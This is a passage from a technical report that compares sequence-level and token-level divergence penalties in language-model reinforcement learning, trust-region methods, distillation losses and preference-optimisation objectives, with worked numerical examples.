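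The sequence-level divergence also bounds the token-level divergence. By a lemma in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), the average token-level squared Hellinger distance at any position is at most four times the sequence-level value. Two models that are close over whole responses are therefore close at a typical prefix of either model.

For some structured distributions the constant is 1. In a Bayesian network, each variable depends directly on a few others, called its parents. Daskalakis and Pan (2016) showed in *Square Hellinger Subadditivity for Bayesian Networks and its Applications to Identity Testing* that the squared Hellinger distance between two such networks is at most a sum with one term per variable, which is the squared Hellinger distance between the two joint distributions of that variable and its parents. If every token depended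 only on the one before, the terms would compare pairs of adjacent tokens. The proof for a three-variable chain, repeated in *GANs with Conditional Independence Graphs* (2020), uses the fact that the third variable depends on the first only through the second. In a language model with full context, the parents of the last token are all the earlier tokens, so the last term is the squared Hellinger distance for the whole sequence. The inequality is then trivially true, because the other terms are non-negative.

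### Growth with length

Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation by KL:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P‖Q)/2)

For whole responses, the chain rule adds up the token-level KL divergences, and the square root is taken only once, after the sum. In the two-token example, this gives 0.42 from reverse KL and 0.41 from forward KL. Both are closer to 0.39 than the better of the two sums is.

The advantage increases with length when the models differ slightly at every token. Suppose each token has two possible values whose probabilities don't depend on the prefix, and the policy has raised the probability of one from 0.50 to 0.51. Each token then adds 0.01 to the summed total variation and 0.0002 nats to the KL divergence.

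| Tokens | Summed total variation | Pinsker bound | True total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 500 | 5 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.68 |

Total variation never exceeds 1, so at 0.01 per token the summed bound is uninformative from 100 tokens on. The sum adds every disagreement at full size, but in an actual response some tokens are more likely under the policy and others under the reference. The evidence about which model wrote the response therefore grows roughly with the square root of its length, as the Pinsker bound for the whole sequence does. Applying Pinsker to each token and then adding the results loses this square-root growth, so 500 tokens at 0.01 each again give a bound of 5.

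Squared Hellinger distance behaves like KL here. *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (2022) lists the conversion TV ≤ √2 · H. For the 500 tokens, the token-level values add up to 0.025. Multiplying this sum by 1, which is valid for independent tokens, gives a sequence-level TV bound of 0.22. Multiplying it by 7, which also covers dependent tokens, gives 0.59, still below the maximum TV of 1.

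Pinsker's inequality gives no information about the total variation distance between sequence distributions once their KL divergence reaches 2 nats. Its bound is also looser than the sum of the token-level total variation distances when most of the disagreement falls on a few tokens.

### The error in a training update

Reinforcement learning often limits how far the policy may move from the behaviour policy, μ, which is the model that generated the training responses. The behaviour policy is usually a slightly older copy of the policy, but the two can give a token different probabilities even when their parameters are identical. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the use of separate software for generation and training, which rounds numbers differently. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token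 through a few of many sub-networks, a tiny rounding difference can also change which sub-networks process a token.

The optimiser has samples from μ but wants to improve the reward under π. Multiplying each reward by the full ratio π(y)/μ(y) would correct for this exactly, at the cost of very high variance on long responses. The usual methods instead maximise a surrogate that treats each token separately:

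L(π) = E_{y∼μ} [R(y) · Σ_t (r_t − 1)], with r_t = π(y_t | s_t)/μ(y_t | s_t)

Token ratios correct the choice of token at each stored prefix, but the prefixes still come from μ, as Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *FlashREINFORCE*. If μ is the reference model in the two-token example and aa has a reward of 1, the true improvement is 0.39, but the surrogate gives 0.25 × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.30. The surrogate omits the term that multiplies the two tokens' changes together, 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.09.

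A trust region is a set of policies close enough to μ for this error to stay small. Qi and colleagues derive two lower bounds on the true improvement for responses of up to T tokens:

J(π) − J(μ) ≥ L(π) − 2ξ · T(T − 1) · D_max²

J(π) − J(μ) ≥ L(π) − 4ξ · D_sum

Here J is the expected reward, ξ is the largest absolute reward, D_max is the largest token-level total variation at any prefix, and D_sum is the expected sum of token-level total variations over μ's prefixes. The factor T(T − 1) follows from the total variation bound above. For each token t, the error contains a term that multiplies the change at that token by the change in the T − t tokens after it. The change in those later tokens is at most (T − t) · D_max, so summing the terms over t gives a factor quadratic in T. In the two-token example, the first bound is 0.30 − 0.36 = −0.06 and the second is 0.30 − 1.80 = −1.50, so neither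 guarantees an improvement.

Li and colleagues calculated such bounds for responses of 4,096 tokens with rewards between 0 and 1. They set the largest token-level KL divergence at any prefix to 0.0001. For the mixed bounds, they also assumed a sequence-level KL divergence of 0.01 and a sequence-level total variation of 0.05.

| Bound on the surrogate's error | Growth with length | Value at 4,096 tokens |
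|---|---|---|
| Classical | T² | 1,677 |
| Pinsker applied to the prefix distributions | T^1.5 | 35 |
| Mixed, using sequence-level KL | T | 8.2 |
| Mixed, using sequence-level total variation | T | 4.1 |

The second row adds up the KL first and then takes the root, as in the table of binary tokens. The linear growth in the last two rows holds only if the sequence-level divergence stays fixed as responses get longer, which is a demanding condition.

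Li and colleagues describe their guarantees as the first non-vacuous ones for long responses. The improvement over the classical bound is large, but 4.1 is still four times the largest possible reward. By comparison, a sequence-level total variation of 0.05 implies that the expected reward has changed by at most 0.05. The T^1.5 bound falls below 1 at this length only if the largest token-level KL is under about 0.000003, and the threshold on that KL in their training runs was 0.05.

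An average cannot replace the maximum in these bounds. If the models have a token-level KL of 1 nat at only one prefix, which μ reaches with probability p, and agree everywhere else, the sequence-level KL is p nats. This can be arbitrarily small, while the maximum token-level KL remains 1 nat. The average is enough to bound the sequence-level divergence itself.

### Limits on single tokens

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the dominant algorithm of this kind, drops a sampled token's gradient when its ratio r_t is outside the interval from 1 − ε to 1 + ε and the update would push the ratio further out. ε is often 0.2. The token-level total variation is half the average of abs(r_t − 1) under μ, so Qi and colleagues describe this rule, called clipping, as a limit on a noisy one-sample estimate of the total variation.

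The estimate can mislead in both directions. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, although only 0.0099 of the probability has moved. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81, which is within the clipping range. If this second change happens at 20 successive positions, the probability of getting the favoured token every time drops from 0.82 to 0.01. The total variation over responses is then at least 0.80, even though none of the favoured tokens would trigger clipping.

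PPO also leaves some large ratios alone. When a token's ratio is far above the range and its advantage is negative, the update would bring the ratio back down, so the full gradient goes through. Li and colleagues warn that the ratio may be numerical noise. A change of routing in a mixture-of-experts model can take a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.9, a ratio of 900. (They give this ratio but print the two probabilities in the opposite order.)

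Qi and colleagues' alternative, DPPO, replaces the ratio test with a divergence between the two next-token distributions. It drops a token's gradient if the divergence exceeds a threshold δ and the update would move the token's ratio further from 1. To save memory, the usual version compares only the sampled token with all other tokens combined, so the total variation becomes abs(π(y_t | s_t) − μ(y_t | s_t)). This estimate never exceeds the true value, but it can fall below it. If the sampled token keeps a probability of 0.5 while the remaining 0.5 moves from one token to another, the estimate is 0 but the true total variation is 0.5.

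DPPO's successor, DRPO, keeps the same boundary but makes the limit gradual. In *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) multiply a token's gradient by 1 − abs(π − μ)/δ when its probability is moving away from its value under μ. The factor reaches zero at the boundary and turns negative beyond it, which pushes the probability back toward the boundary. The optimal probability for each token, considered alone, is exactly δ away from its probability under μ. The objective does not reduce this distance for longer responses.

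Qi and colleagues also tested how little masking is enough to keep training stable. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems. Without a trust region, training eventually collapsed. It remained stable when they blocked only negative-advantage updates on sampled tokens whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5, which were at most 0.5% of all updates. Training still collapsed with a cut-off of 0.8. It also collapsed with a cut-off of 0.5 when they measured the fall from probabilities recomputed by the training software, instead of those from the software that generated the responses. Rare, large shifts in probability therefore caused most of the instability in this set-up. This is consistent with the bounds' dependence on the maximum, but it doesn't show that the bounds held.

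### Limits on whole responses

Li and colleagues argue that masking individual tokens cannot restore the guarantee, because masking changes which gradients enter the update but leaves the two models as different as before, and later tokens are still conditioned on the masked one. Their method, Trust Region Masking, drops the whole response if the KL divergence at any of its tokens exceeds δ. Hu and colleagues' FlashREINFORCE drops the response if the average divergence over its tokens exceeds δ, using the same comparison of the sampled token with the rest. An earlier method, Seq-MIS, applies its threshold to the sequence ratio.

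If each kind of limit held at every prefix, or for every response in the case of the sequence ratio, the results above would bound the total variation between π and μ over whole responses. The thresholds below are a common setting for PPO, a value Yao and colleagues use to illustrate DPPO, and settings from the training runs of Li and Hu and their colleagues. The last threshold is only an illustration.

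| Limit | Threshold | Bound on sequence-level total variation | Length at which the bound reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token ratio within 1 ± ε | 0.2 | Tε/2 | 10 tokens |
| Token-level total variation at most δ | 0.2 | Tδ | 5 tokens |
| Largest token-level KL at most δ | 0.05 | √(Tδ/2) | 40 tokens |
| Mean token-level KL at most δ | 0.001 | √(Tδ/2) | 2,000 tokens |
| Sequence ratio within 1 ± c | 0.2 | c/2 | never |

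Only the limit on the sequence ratio is independent of length, and it discards a lot of data. For the 500 binary tokens shifted from 0.50 to 0.51, every token ratio is 0.98 or 1.02, so PPO would clip nothing. But about 63% of the responses have a sequence ratio outside 0.8 to 1.2. Similarly, when Hu and colleagues limited the geometric mean of the token ratios to between 0.999 and 1.001, the limit rejected up to 99% of the data, and training collapsed.

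None of the methods makes its limit hold everywhere. Clipping and masking remove gradients for some sampled tokens, but the remaining updates change the same parameters and can still move those tokens' probabilities. A test on whole responses covers only the prefixes in the sample. Li and colleagues' theorem requires the KL limit to hold at every prefix that μ can reach. If the mask rejects any response, that condition has failed and the error bound no longer applies. They recommend treating the acceptance rate as a diagnostic and keeping it above 70%. They also prove a guarantee without the condition, which subtracts the rejection rate and the sequence-level total variation from the guaranteed improvement, but it loses the original error bound's slower growth with length.

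Testing the largest value in a response also rejects longer responses more often. If one token in 10,000 exceeds the limit, independently of the others, the test rejects about 10% of 1,000-token responses and 63% of 10,000-token responses. Testing the average avoids this, but allows the total divergence to grow in proportion to the length. Hu and colleagues' bound on the surrogate's error contains T² times an average KL, so if the threshold on the average is fixed, the guarantee weakens quadratically in T.

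In practice, both kinds of test have helped at thresholds far looser than the theory requires. When Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, training remained stable with a limit of either 0.05 on the largest KL or 0.001 on the average KL. Training failed when they doubled either limit and used it alone, but it worked when they applied both doubled limits together.

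Hu and colleagues compared rejecting whole responses with masking single tokens on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using the same divergence and a threshold of 0.001 for both. Training stayed stable for 2,160 steps when they rejected whole responses, while masking tokens led to a collapse by step 1,237, with accuracy on one benchmark falling from a peak of 51.9% to 26.3%. They attribute the collapse to masked tokens still influencing the prefixes of later tokens. The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because 0.001 is a much stricter limit for a single token than for an average over hundreds of them. In a separate experiment on another model of the same size, accuracy after about 5,900 updates was 33.7% with the whole-response test and 30.6% without it.

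## The token-level penalties used in practice

Most token-level penalties have the same general form:

penalty = E_{y∼q} [w(y) · Σ_t D(π(· | s_t), π_ref(· | s_t))]

Here D is a divergence between next-token distributions, and q is the source of the responses, and therefore of the prefixes. The weight w(y) is 1 if the penalty sums over a response and 1/T if it averages over the response's T tokens. The formula does not specify whether to compute D over the full vocabulary or estimate it from the one token that appears in the response. It also does not specify whether the gradient accounts for any dependence of q on the policy.

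### Penalties in reinforcement learning

The usual recipe for PPO with human feedback puts the penalty in the reward for each token:

r_t = −β · log[π(y_t | s_t)/π_ref(y_t | s_t)], plus r(x, y) at the last token

Training software computes each sampled token's log ratio once, after the policy has sampled the response, and then treats it as a constant. This log ratio is the k1 estimator of the token-level reverse KL, which uses only the sampled token. The log ratios sum to the log of the sequence ratio, so the total penalty for a response is β · log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]. In the two-token example with β = 1, the penalty is 0.940 for aa, −0.446 for ab and −0.916 for both ba and bb. A negative penalty raises the reward of a response that is less likely under the policy than under the reference. The average penalty over the policy's samples is 0.347, the sequence-level reverse KL.

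PPO credits each token with the rewards that follow it. Without discounting, the update for a token therefore also reflects the penalties at the later prefixes it leads to. This is how the method accounts for the policy's effect on which prefixes occur.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops PPO's value network, which predicts the expected reward, and scores each response against other responses to the same prompt. It also moves the penalty from the reward into the loss. For each response, GRPO subtracts

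β · (1/T) · Σ_t [ρ_t − log ρ_t − 1], with ρ_t = π_ref(y_t | s_t)/π(y_t | s_t)

The bracket is the k3 estimator, which is never negative. It equals the log ratio from the PPO penalty plus ρ_t − 1, a term that averages to zero when the policy samples the token. In the example, the bracket is 0.095 if the first token is a and 0.584 if it is b. Weighted by the policy's probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, these values average to 0.193, the token-level reverse KL.

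Dividing by the response length T changes the scale of the penalty. The GRPO term is 0.095 for aa, 0.339 for ab and 0.292 for ba and bb. Its average is 0.173, half of the sequence-level value, because every response has two tokens. When lengths vary, no single factor converts one penalty into the other. The optimiser differentiates the term with the sampled response held fixed, so the gradient omits the effect of policy changes on later prefixes.

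### Choosing the divergence and the prefixes separately

PPO and GRPO both combine token-level reverse KL with prefixes from the policy. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, argue that this combination is often inherited from a derivation, although the divergence and the source of the prefixes could be chosen separately. When a derivation starts from a sequence-level KL, the chain rule pairs reverse KL with prefixes from the policy and forward KL with prefixes from the reference.

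A derivation that starts from next-token distributions does not have this constraint, as Zhao and colleagues had already shown with their four objectives in May 2026. They also propose mixing the two KL directions at each prefix, w · KL(π_ref‖π) + (1 − w) · KL(π‖π_ref), where the prefixes can come from either model.

Choosing the source of prefixes and the KL direction separately matters in practice because they serve different purposes. Sampling prefixes from the policy trains it on the text it will produce. The direction of the KL determines which errors at a prefix are penalized most. Under the sequence-level derivation, sampling prefixes from the policy also requires reverse KL. Zucchet and Linderman point out that Shenfeld and colleagues, in a 2026 paper on self-distillation, report using reverse KL although their code uses forward KL.

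Sequence-level reverse KL with a reward has a known optimum, the tilted reference, but that result doesn't carry over to a mixed pairing. This matters less in pure distillation, because every pairing is minimized by the same student, one that matches its teacher at every prefix. A reward pulls the policy away from the reference, so different penalties lead to different trade-offs between reward and closeness to the reference, even for a model with unlimited capacity.

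The choice of divergence has little effect while the models are close. Zucchet and Linderman show that the forward and reverse KL gradients agree to first order for any fixed source of prefixes, provided that no token's probability has changed by a large factor. If the policy moves the probability of one of two possible tokens from 0.50 to 0.51, both divergences are 0.00020. If it moves that probability to 0.80, they are 0.223 and 0.193. A small average KL does not guarantee agreement, since a rare token's probability can change by a large factor and add almost nothing to the average.

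### Distillation losses

Distillation has produced the widest range of token-level penalties. In the formulas below, the student is again π and the teacher π_ref.

Generalised knowledge distillation, which Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, introduced, allows any divergence at each token and averages it over the response:

D(y) = (1/T) · Σ_t D(π_ref(· | s_t)‖π(· | s_t))

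The source of the prefixes is also adjustable. Each training step randomly uses either a batch of responses that the student has just generated or a batch from a fixed dataset. Agarwal and colleagues tried setting the probability of using the student's responses to 0, 0.5 and 1. The loss uses the full next-token distributions, and its gradient does not pass through the sampling, which they say keeps training stable and limits the compute it needs.

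They also combine the loss with a reward:

(1 − α) · E[r(y)] − α · E_{y∼π}[D(y)]

This is the penalised objective from the beginning of the report, with a token-level average as the penalty. Up to an overall factor, the penalty's coefficient β is α/(1 − α), so α = 0.5 corresponds to β = 1.

For developers who want to change an existing reinforcement learning set-up only slightly, Agarwal and colleagues recommend reverse KL or a generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence with weight 0.9:

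JS_λ = λ · KL(π_ref‖m) + (1 − λ) · KL(π‖m), with m = λ · π_ref + (1 − λ) · π

Here m is the plain token-level mixture, so the sum is not a sequence-level Jensen–Shannon divergence. The two recommended options differ greatly in scale. For the earlier example token, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 against 0.5 and 0.5, reverse KL is 0.193 and JS₀.₉ is 0.017. Replacing reverse KL with JS₀.₉ at the same coefficient therefore makes the penalty in this example about eleven times weaker.

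The formula gives zero at λ = 0 and λ = 1. According to Zucchet and Linderman, implementations substitute the exact forward and reverse KL at those settings, so the scale jumps there. They consider this harmless in their experiments because the Adam optimiser almost cancels the overall scale of a loss. That argument applies only to distillation without a reward, because once the objective includes a reward, the scale of the penalty relative to the reward determines how far the policy moves.

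The f-DISTILL losses of Wen and colleagues sum over tokens instead of averaging. Each loss uses one response from each model it needs samples from, and the full vocabulary at every prefix of that response. Their "KL" is what this report calls forward KL.

| Loss | Terms on a response from π_ref | Terms on a response from π |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | Σ_t KL(π_ref‖π) | none |
| Reverse KL | none | Σ_t KL(π‖π_ref) |
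| Jensen–Shannon | ½ Σ_t KL(π_ref‖m) | ½ Σ_t KL(π‖m) |
| Total variation | ½ Σ_t TV(π, π_ref) | ½ Σ_t TV(π, π_ref) |

The total variation loss averages the two upper bounds given earlier, one for each source of prefixes, because Wen and colleagues expect the combination to be more robust. In the two-token example, the average is 0.495 and the true sequence-level distance is 0.39.

The last two losses need samples from both models. The teacher doesn't change, so Wen and colleagues generate its responses once, before training, and reuse them. They have to generate new student responses during training, and a randomly initialised student generates poor ones, so they first train it with a conventional distillation method. During f-DISTILL itself, the gradient flows through the probabilities of all candidate tokens at each sampled prefix, but not through the sampling of the prefix.

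Two older methods are cruder versions of these losses. SeqKD trains the student to reproduce one high-probability response from the teacher, which replaces the teacher's distribution at each prefix with a single token. ENGINE minimises the average of −log π_ref over the student's output. This is reverse KL without the student's entropy term, so the loss is lowest when the student puts all its probability on the teacher's most likely response.

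Zucchet and Linderman analyse a recipe from Thinking Machines Lab that uses the same sampled log ratio as the PPO penalty. The recipe takes the negative log ratio as each token's advantage. Unlike the PPO version, it gives a token no credit for later tokens, so it doesn't account for the prefixes that follow.

### Truncating the vocabulary

Computing a divergence over the full vocabulary takes a lot of memory. A response of 4,096 tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000 requires about 410 million probabilities per model, or 1.6 gigabytes at four bytes each. Many implementations therefore keep only the k most likely tokens at each prefix. The developer has to choose which model's ranking to use and how to handle the total probability of the tokens left out.

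Suppose the policy gives the kept tokens a total probability of M, and the reference gives them M_ref. Renormalising divides the policy's probabilities for these tokens by M and the reference's by M_ref, so that each set sums to 1, and then compares the two sets. The alternative, a tail bucket, treats all other tokens as one extra token with probability 1 − M under the policy and 1 − M_ref under the reference.

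For reverse KL, an exact identity shows what each treatment leaves out:

KL(π‖π_ref) = KL(M‖M_ref) + M · KL(kept tokens) + (1 − M) · KL(other tokens)

The first term compares how the two distributions divide probability between the kept tokens and all other tokens. The other two terms compare the renormalised distributions within each group. Merging the other tokens into a tail bucket drops the third term, so the result can underestimate the full divergence but never exceed it. Renormalising over the kept tokens leaves only the second term, without its factor M.

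As an illustration, take a vocabulary of four tokens to which the policy gives probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and the reference 0.25, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.30. The full reverse KL is 0.361. With k = 2:

| Ranking that selects the tokens | Tokens kept | Renormalised | Tail bucket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's | first and second | 0 | 0.335 |
| Reference's | third and fourth | 0.131 | 0.361 |

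The policy has doubled the total probability of the first two tokens from 0.40 to 0.80. Renormalising over them gives a divergence of zero because their ratio is unchanged. As Zucchet and Linderman note, a renormalised loss does not constrain the total probability of the kept tokens, and it has no gradient for the tokens outside the set. The tail bucket is therefore safer for a penalty meant to limit drift, although it does not measure changes among the tokens inside the bucket.

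Their self-distillation experiments by default keep the student's top 100 tokens and group the rest into a tail bucket. The test in DPPO uses the same construction but keeps only the sampled token. Zhao and colleagues compute the exact divergence without truncation. Their software processes the vocabulary in pieces and keeps only running totals, so it doesn't need to store a full distribution for each position.

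### Penalties on preference data

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, a preferred one y_w and a rejected one y_l. It needs neither a reward model nor new samples from the policy. Solving the formula for the tilted reference for the reward gives r(x, y) = β · log u(y) + β · log Z(x), where u is the sequence ratio. The term with Z is the same for both responses and cancels when they are compared. If the probability of a preference depends on the difference in reward through the logistic function σ, as in the Bradley–Terry model, the loss for a pair is

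−log σ(β · log u(y_w) − β · log u(y_l))

DPO has no separate penalty term. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, add one because they found that divergence under DPO grew faster on rejected responses than on preferred ones. Their method, TDPO, uses a "sequential KL" along a given response:

SeqKL(y) = Σ_t KL(π_ref(· | s_t)‖π(· | s_t))

This is token-level forward KL over the full vocabulary, although the derivation begins with a reverse KL constraint at each prefix. Under that constraint, the best next-token distribution is again the reference, tilted by the expected final reward after each token. The advantage of a token is that expected reward minus its average under the reference. Solving for the advantage gives β times the token's log ratio plus β · KL(π_ref‖π). The KL term is forward because the average is taken under the reference.

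Adding up the advantages of each response and taking the difference gives the first version of the loss:

−log σ(β · log u(y_w) − β · log u(y_l) − δ), with δ = β · SeqKL(y_l) − β · SeqKL(y_w)

If the preferred response in the two-token example is aa, the rejected one is bb, and β = 1, the DPO margin is 0.940 + 0.916 = 1.856. SeqKL is 0.446 along aa and 0.223 along bb, so δ is −0.223, and subtracting it raises the margin to 2.079. The divergence at the first token always cancels in δ because the responses have the same first prefix, the prompt.

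The signs have an awkward consequence, which Zeng and colleagues discuss. The loss falls when SeqKL rises on the preferred response, so training pushes the policy away from the reference there. Their second version, TDPO₂, still uses the value of that term but blocks its gradient. It replaces δ with

α · (β · SeqKL(y_l) − stop-gradient[β · SeqKL(y_w)])

Its explicit gradient therefore reduces divergence only at the prefixes of rejected responses. They set α to 0.5 in most of their experiments.

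SeqKL averages to the sequence-level forward KL when responses are sampled from the reference model. TDPO evaluates it on the responses in its dataset, regardless of their source. In one experiment, Zeng and colleagues first trained the reference model on the preferred responses to bring its distribution closer to that of the dataset. This training doesn't cover the rejected responses, where the penalty's gradient acts.

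In *TokenRatio*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) object that TDPO still assumes a preference between whole responses and only redistributes it over the tokens. Their alternative, TBPO, assumes a preference at every position t between the next tokens of the preferred and rejected responses. These tokens usually follow different prefixes, so the comparison needs a correction for how good each prefix already is. In one version of TBPO, the exact correction is a difference of two forward KL divergences, like TDPO's δ at a single position, but in practice Nguyen and colleagues use estimates that take less computation. Assuming a preference at every position is also a strong assumption, since a preferred response can contain a poor token and a rejected response can contain a good one.

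All of these losses depend on the policy only at prefixes in the dataset. *Soft Preference Optimization* (2024) criticises DPO on this ground, because the dataset contains a tiny fraction of possible responses and the model can shift a long way on the others. Its own loss has two parts. The first, −(1/α) · log[π(y_w)^α/(π(y_w)^α + π(y_l)^α)], fits the preferences without a reference model. The second is a penalty on the policy's own responses:

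Σ_t Σ_v π(v | s_t) · log[π(v | s_t)/π_ref(v | s_t)]

The inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Generating responses is slow, so the method samples a new batch only periodically and reuses it for the steps in between.

By the chain rule, the average of this penalty over responses sampled from the current policy is exactly the sequence-level reverse KL. The paper describes the penalty as a biased estimate of the sequence-level KL, used because its variance is lower, but with fresh samples the estimate is unbiased. In the example, the penalty is 0.385 on a response that begins with a and 0.193 on one that begins with b, and the average is 0.347. Reusing old responses does introduce a bias. If they were sampled when the policy still equalled the reference, the average is 0.289. Differentiating the penalty with the prefixes held fixed also leaves out part of the gradient, even when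 the samples are fresh.

### Exact sequence ratios

Some preference losses use a divergence other than KL without splitting it into tokens. They use the exact sequence ratio of each response in the dataset. Wang and colleagues' f-DPO replaces the logarithm in the DPO loss with the derivative of f:

−log σ(β · f′(u(y_w)) − β · f′(u(y_l)))

This follows from their result that the reward at the optimal policy is β · f′(u) plus a constant, which cancels within a pair. With reverse KL, f′(u) is log u + 1 and the loss is ordinary DPO. For other divergences, applying f′ to the whole sequence ratio can give a different value from applying it to each token ratio and adding the results. With chi-squared, f′(u) is 2(u − 1), which gives 3.12 for the sequence ratio of aa in the example, while adding the values for its two token ratios gives 2.40.

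Chi-squared alone does not quite fit this scheme, because the formula for the reward fails wherever the best policy gives a response zero probability. Chi-squared preference optimisation, or χPO, therefore penalises half the chi-squared divergence plus the reverse KL. The derivative becomes u + log u, which tends to minus infinity as u approaches zero, so the best policy never gives a response zero probability.

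The exact ratio of a long response can be extremely large or small. If the log ratio averages 0.05 per token, then after 400 tokens log u is 20 and u is 4.9 × 10⁸. The divergence scales a response's gradient by the derivative of f′ with respect to log u, which is shown in the table.

| Divergence | f′(u) | Factor | At log u = −20 | At log u = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | log u + 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
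| Forward KL | −1/u | 1/u | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Jensen–Shannon | log(2u/(1 + u)) | 1/(1 + u) | 1.0 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Chi-squared | 2(u − 1) | 2u | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 9.7 × 10⁸ |
| χPO | u + log u | 1 + u | 1.0 | 4.9 × 10⁸ |

With forward KL, a preferred response that has become very unlikely can produce an enormous update. With chi-squared or χPO, a rejected response that has become very likely can do the same. Pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin contribute almost nothing, because the logistic function is flat there. Jensen–Shannon avoids these enormous updates, but its gradient nearly vanishes for any response that has become much more likely.

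Rounding errors grow in the same way. An error of 0.1 in log u shifts the reverse KL value by 0.1 whatever the ratio is, but at log u = 20 it shifts the chi-squared value by about 10⁸. u can also overflow, which happens in standard 16-bit floating-point numbers when log u passes 11.1 and in 32-bit numbers when it passes 88.7.

Clipping can limit these problems if it is applied to the log ratio before exponentiation, or to the difference between the two rewards. With a cap of 20 on the log ratio inside the u term, a χPO loss has a finite gradient everywhere. Above the cap, only the log u term still depends on the policy, so the loss behaves like DPO for those responses. χPO clips the reward difference to a range set by the largest possible reward, and pairs outside that range have no gradient. If many responses in the dataset reach either limit, the loss no longer imposes the χ² divergence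 it is named after.

An exact ratio also doesn't fully constrain the policy. With a pair of responses aa and bb, the loss depends only on the probabilities of those two responses. The policy can divide the remaining probability between ab and ba in any way without changing the loss, so the objection in *Soft Preference Optimization* applies to f-DPO and χPO as much as to DPO.

### Comparison of the methods

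In the table, "fixed" means that the prefixes come from a dataset and don't depend on the policy, so the gradient doesn't have to account for sampling them.

| Method | Divergence at each token | Source of prefixes | Over length | Tokens compared | Gradient accounts for sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-style penalty | Reverse KL (k1) | Policy | Sum | Sampled token | Yes, through later rewards |
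| GRPO | Reverse KL (k3) | Policy | Average | Sampled token | No |
| Generalised knowledge distillation | Any | Policy, dataset or both | Average | Full vocabulary | No |
| f-DISTILL | Forward KL, reverse KL, Jensen–Shannon or total variation | Policy, reference or both | Sum | Full vocabulary | No |
| TDPO | Forward KL | Preferred and rejected responses | Sum | Full vocabulary | Fixed |
| Soft Preference Optimization | Reverse KL | Policy, refreshed at intervals | Sum | Full vocabulary | No |
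| f-DPO and χPO | None; f′ of the sequence ratio | Preferred and rejected responses | Product of token ratios | Tokens in the response | Fixed |

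## What a token-level penalty constrains

During training, a policy stops moving away from the reference model when the extra reward no longer exceeds the extra penalty. That point can depend on whether the penalty compares whole responses or next-token distributions. For reverse KL, with prefixes sampled from the policy and no discounting, both penalties lead to the same optimal policy. For most other divergences, the optimal policies differ, and the two penalties can rank policies differently by how far they have moved from the reference.

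### The optimum, token by token

A penalty at every token makes text generation a regularised Markov decision process. In a Markov decision process, an agent observes a state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to another state. For a language model, the state is the prefix and the action is the next token. *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin, 2019) analyses the case in which a strongly convex function of the agent's action probabilities is subtracted from the reward at each state. Most token-level f-divergences from the reference model are strongly convex, but total variation is not.

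Let V(s) be the best value the policy can reach from the prefix s, counting both the reward and the penalties still to come. For a complete response, V is the reward r(y). For a shorter prefix,

V(s) = max_p [Σ_v p(v) · V(s, v) − β · D_f(p‖π_ref(· | s))]

where p is a next-token distribution and (s, v) is the prefix with the token v added. This recursion runs from the last token back to the first. Geist and colleagues prove that taking the maximising distribution at every state gives the unique best policy. They assume a discount factor γ below 1, which shrinks later rewards and penalties so that the recursion converges even if the interaction never ends. Responses of limited length don't need one. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) uses the undiscounted recursion for KL, with a baseline policy in the reference model's place.

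For reverse KL, the maximisation has a closed form, which Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, use to build a training method:

V(s) = β · log Σ_v π_ref(v | s) · exp(V(s, v)/β)

π(v | s) = π_ref(v | s) · exp[(V(s, v) − V(s))/β]

Now multiply the token probabilities along a response. Each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain:

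π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp[(r(x, y) − V(x))/β]

This is the tilted reference, the optimum under sequence-level KL. The two penalties are equal for every policy by the chain rule, which gives the same result more directly. But the recursion also shows that each token's log ratio is proportional to the change in V, which rises with the later reward the token leads to and falls with the later divergence.

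The cancellation no longer holds with discounting. In the two-token example, with a reward of 1 for aa and β = 0.25, the best policy gives aa a probability of 0.948 and each of the other three responses 0.017. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 per token, the probability of aa falls to 0.935 and that of ba rises to 0.024, while ab stays at 0.017, even though ab and ba earn the same reward. Brown and colleagues state the equivalence only for γ = 1, the only value they use for language models.

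The values must also include later penalties and later improvement in the policy. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, studies token-level targets built from the advantages of the model that generated the data. These advantages assume that the same model also writes the rest of the response. The product of the token-level targets matches the response-level optimum only if the accumulated normalising constants are the same for every response. If the reference generates the data in the example, the product assigns aa a probability of 0.865 instead of 0.948, and assigns 0.016 to ab and 0.060 to ba. Zhang recovers the response-level target by replacing the advantages with the optimal values.

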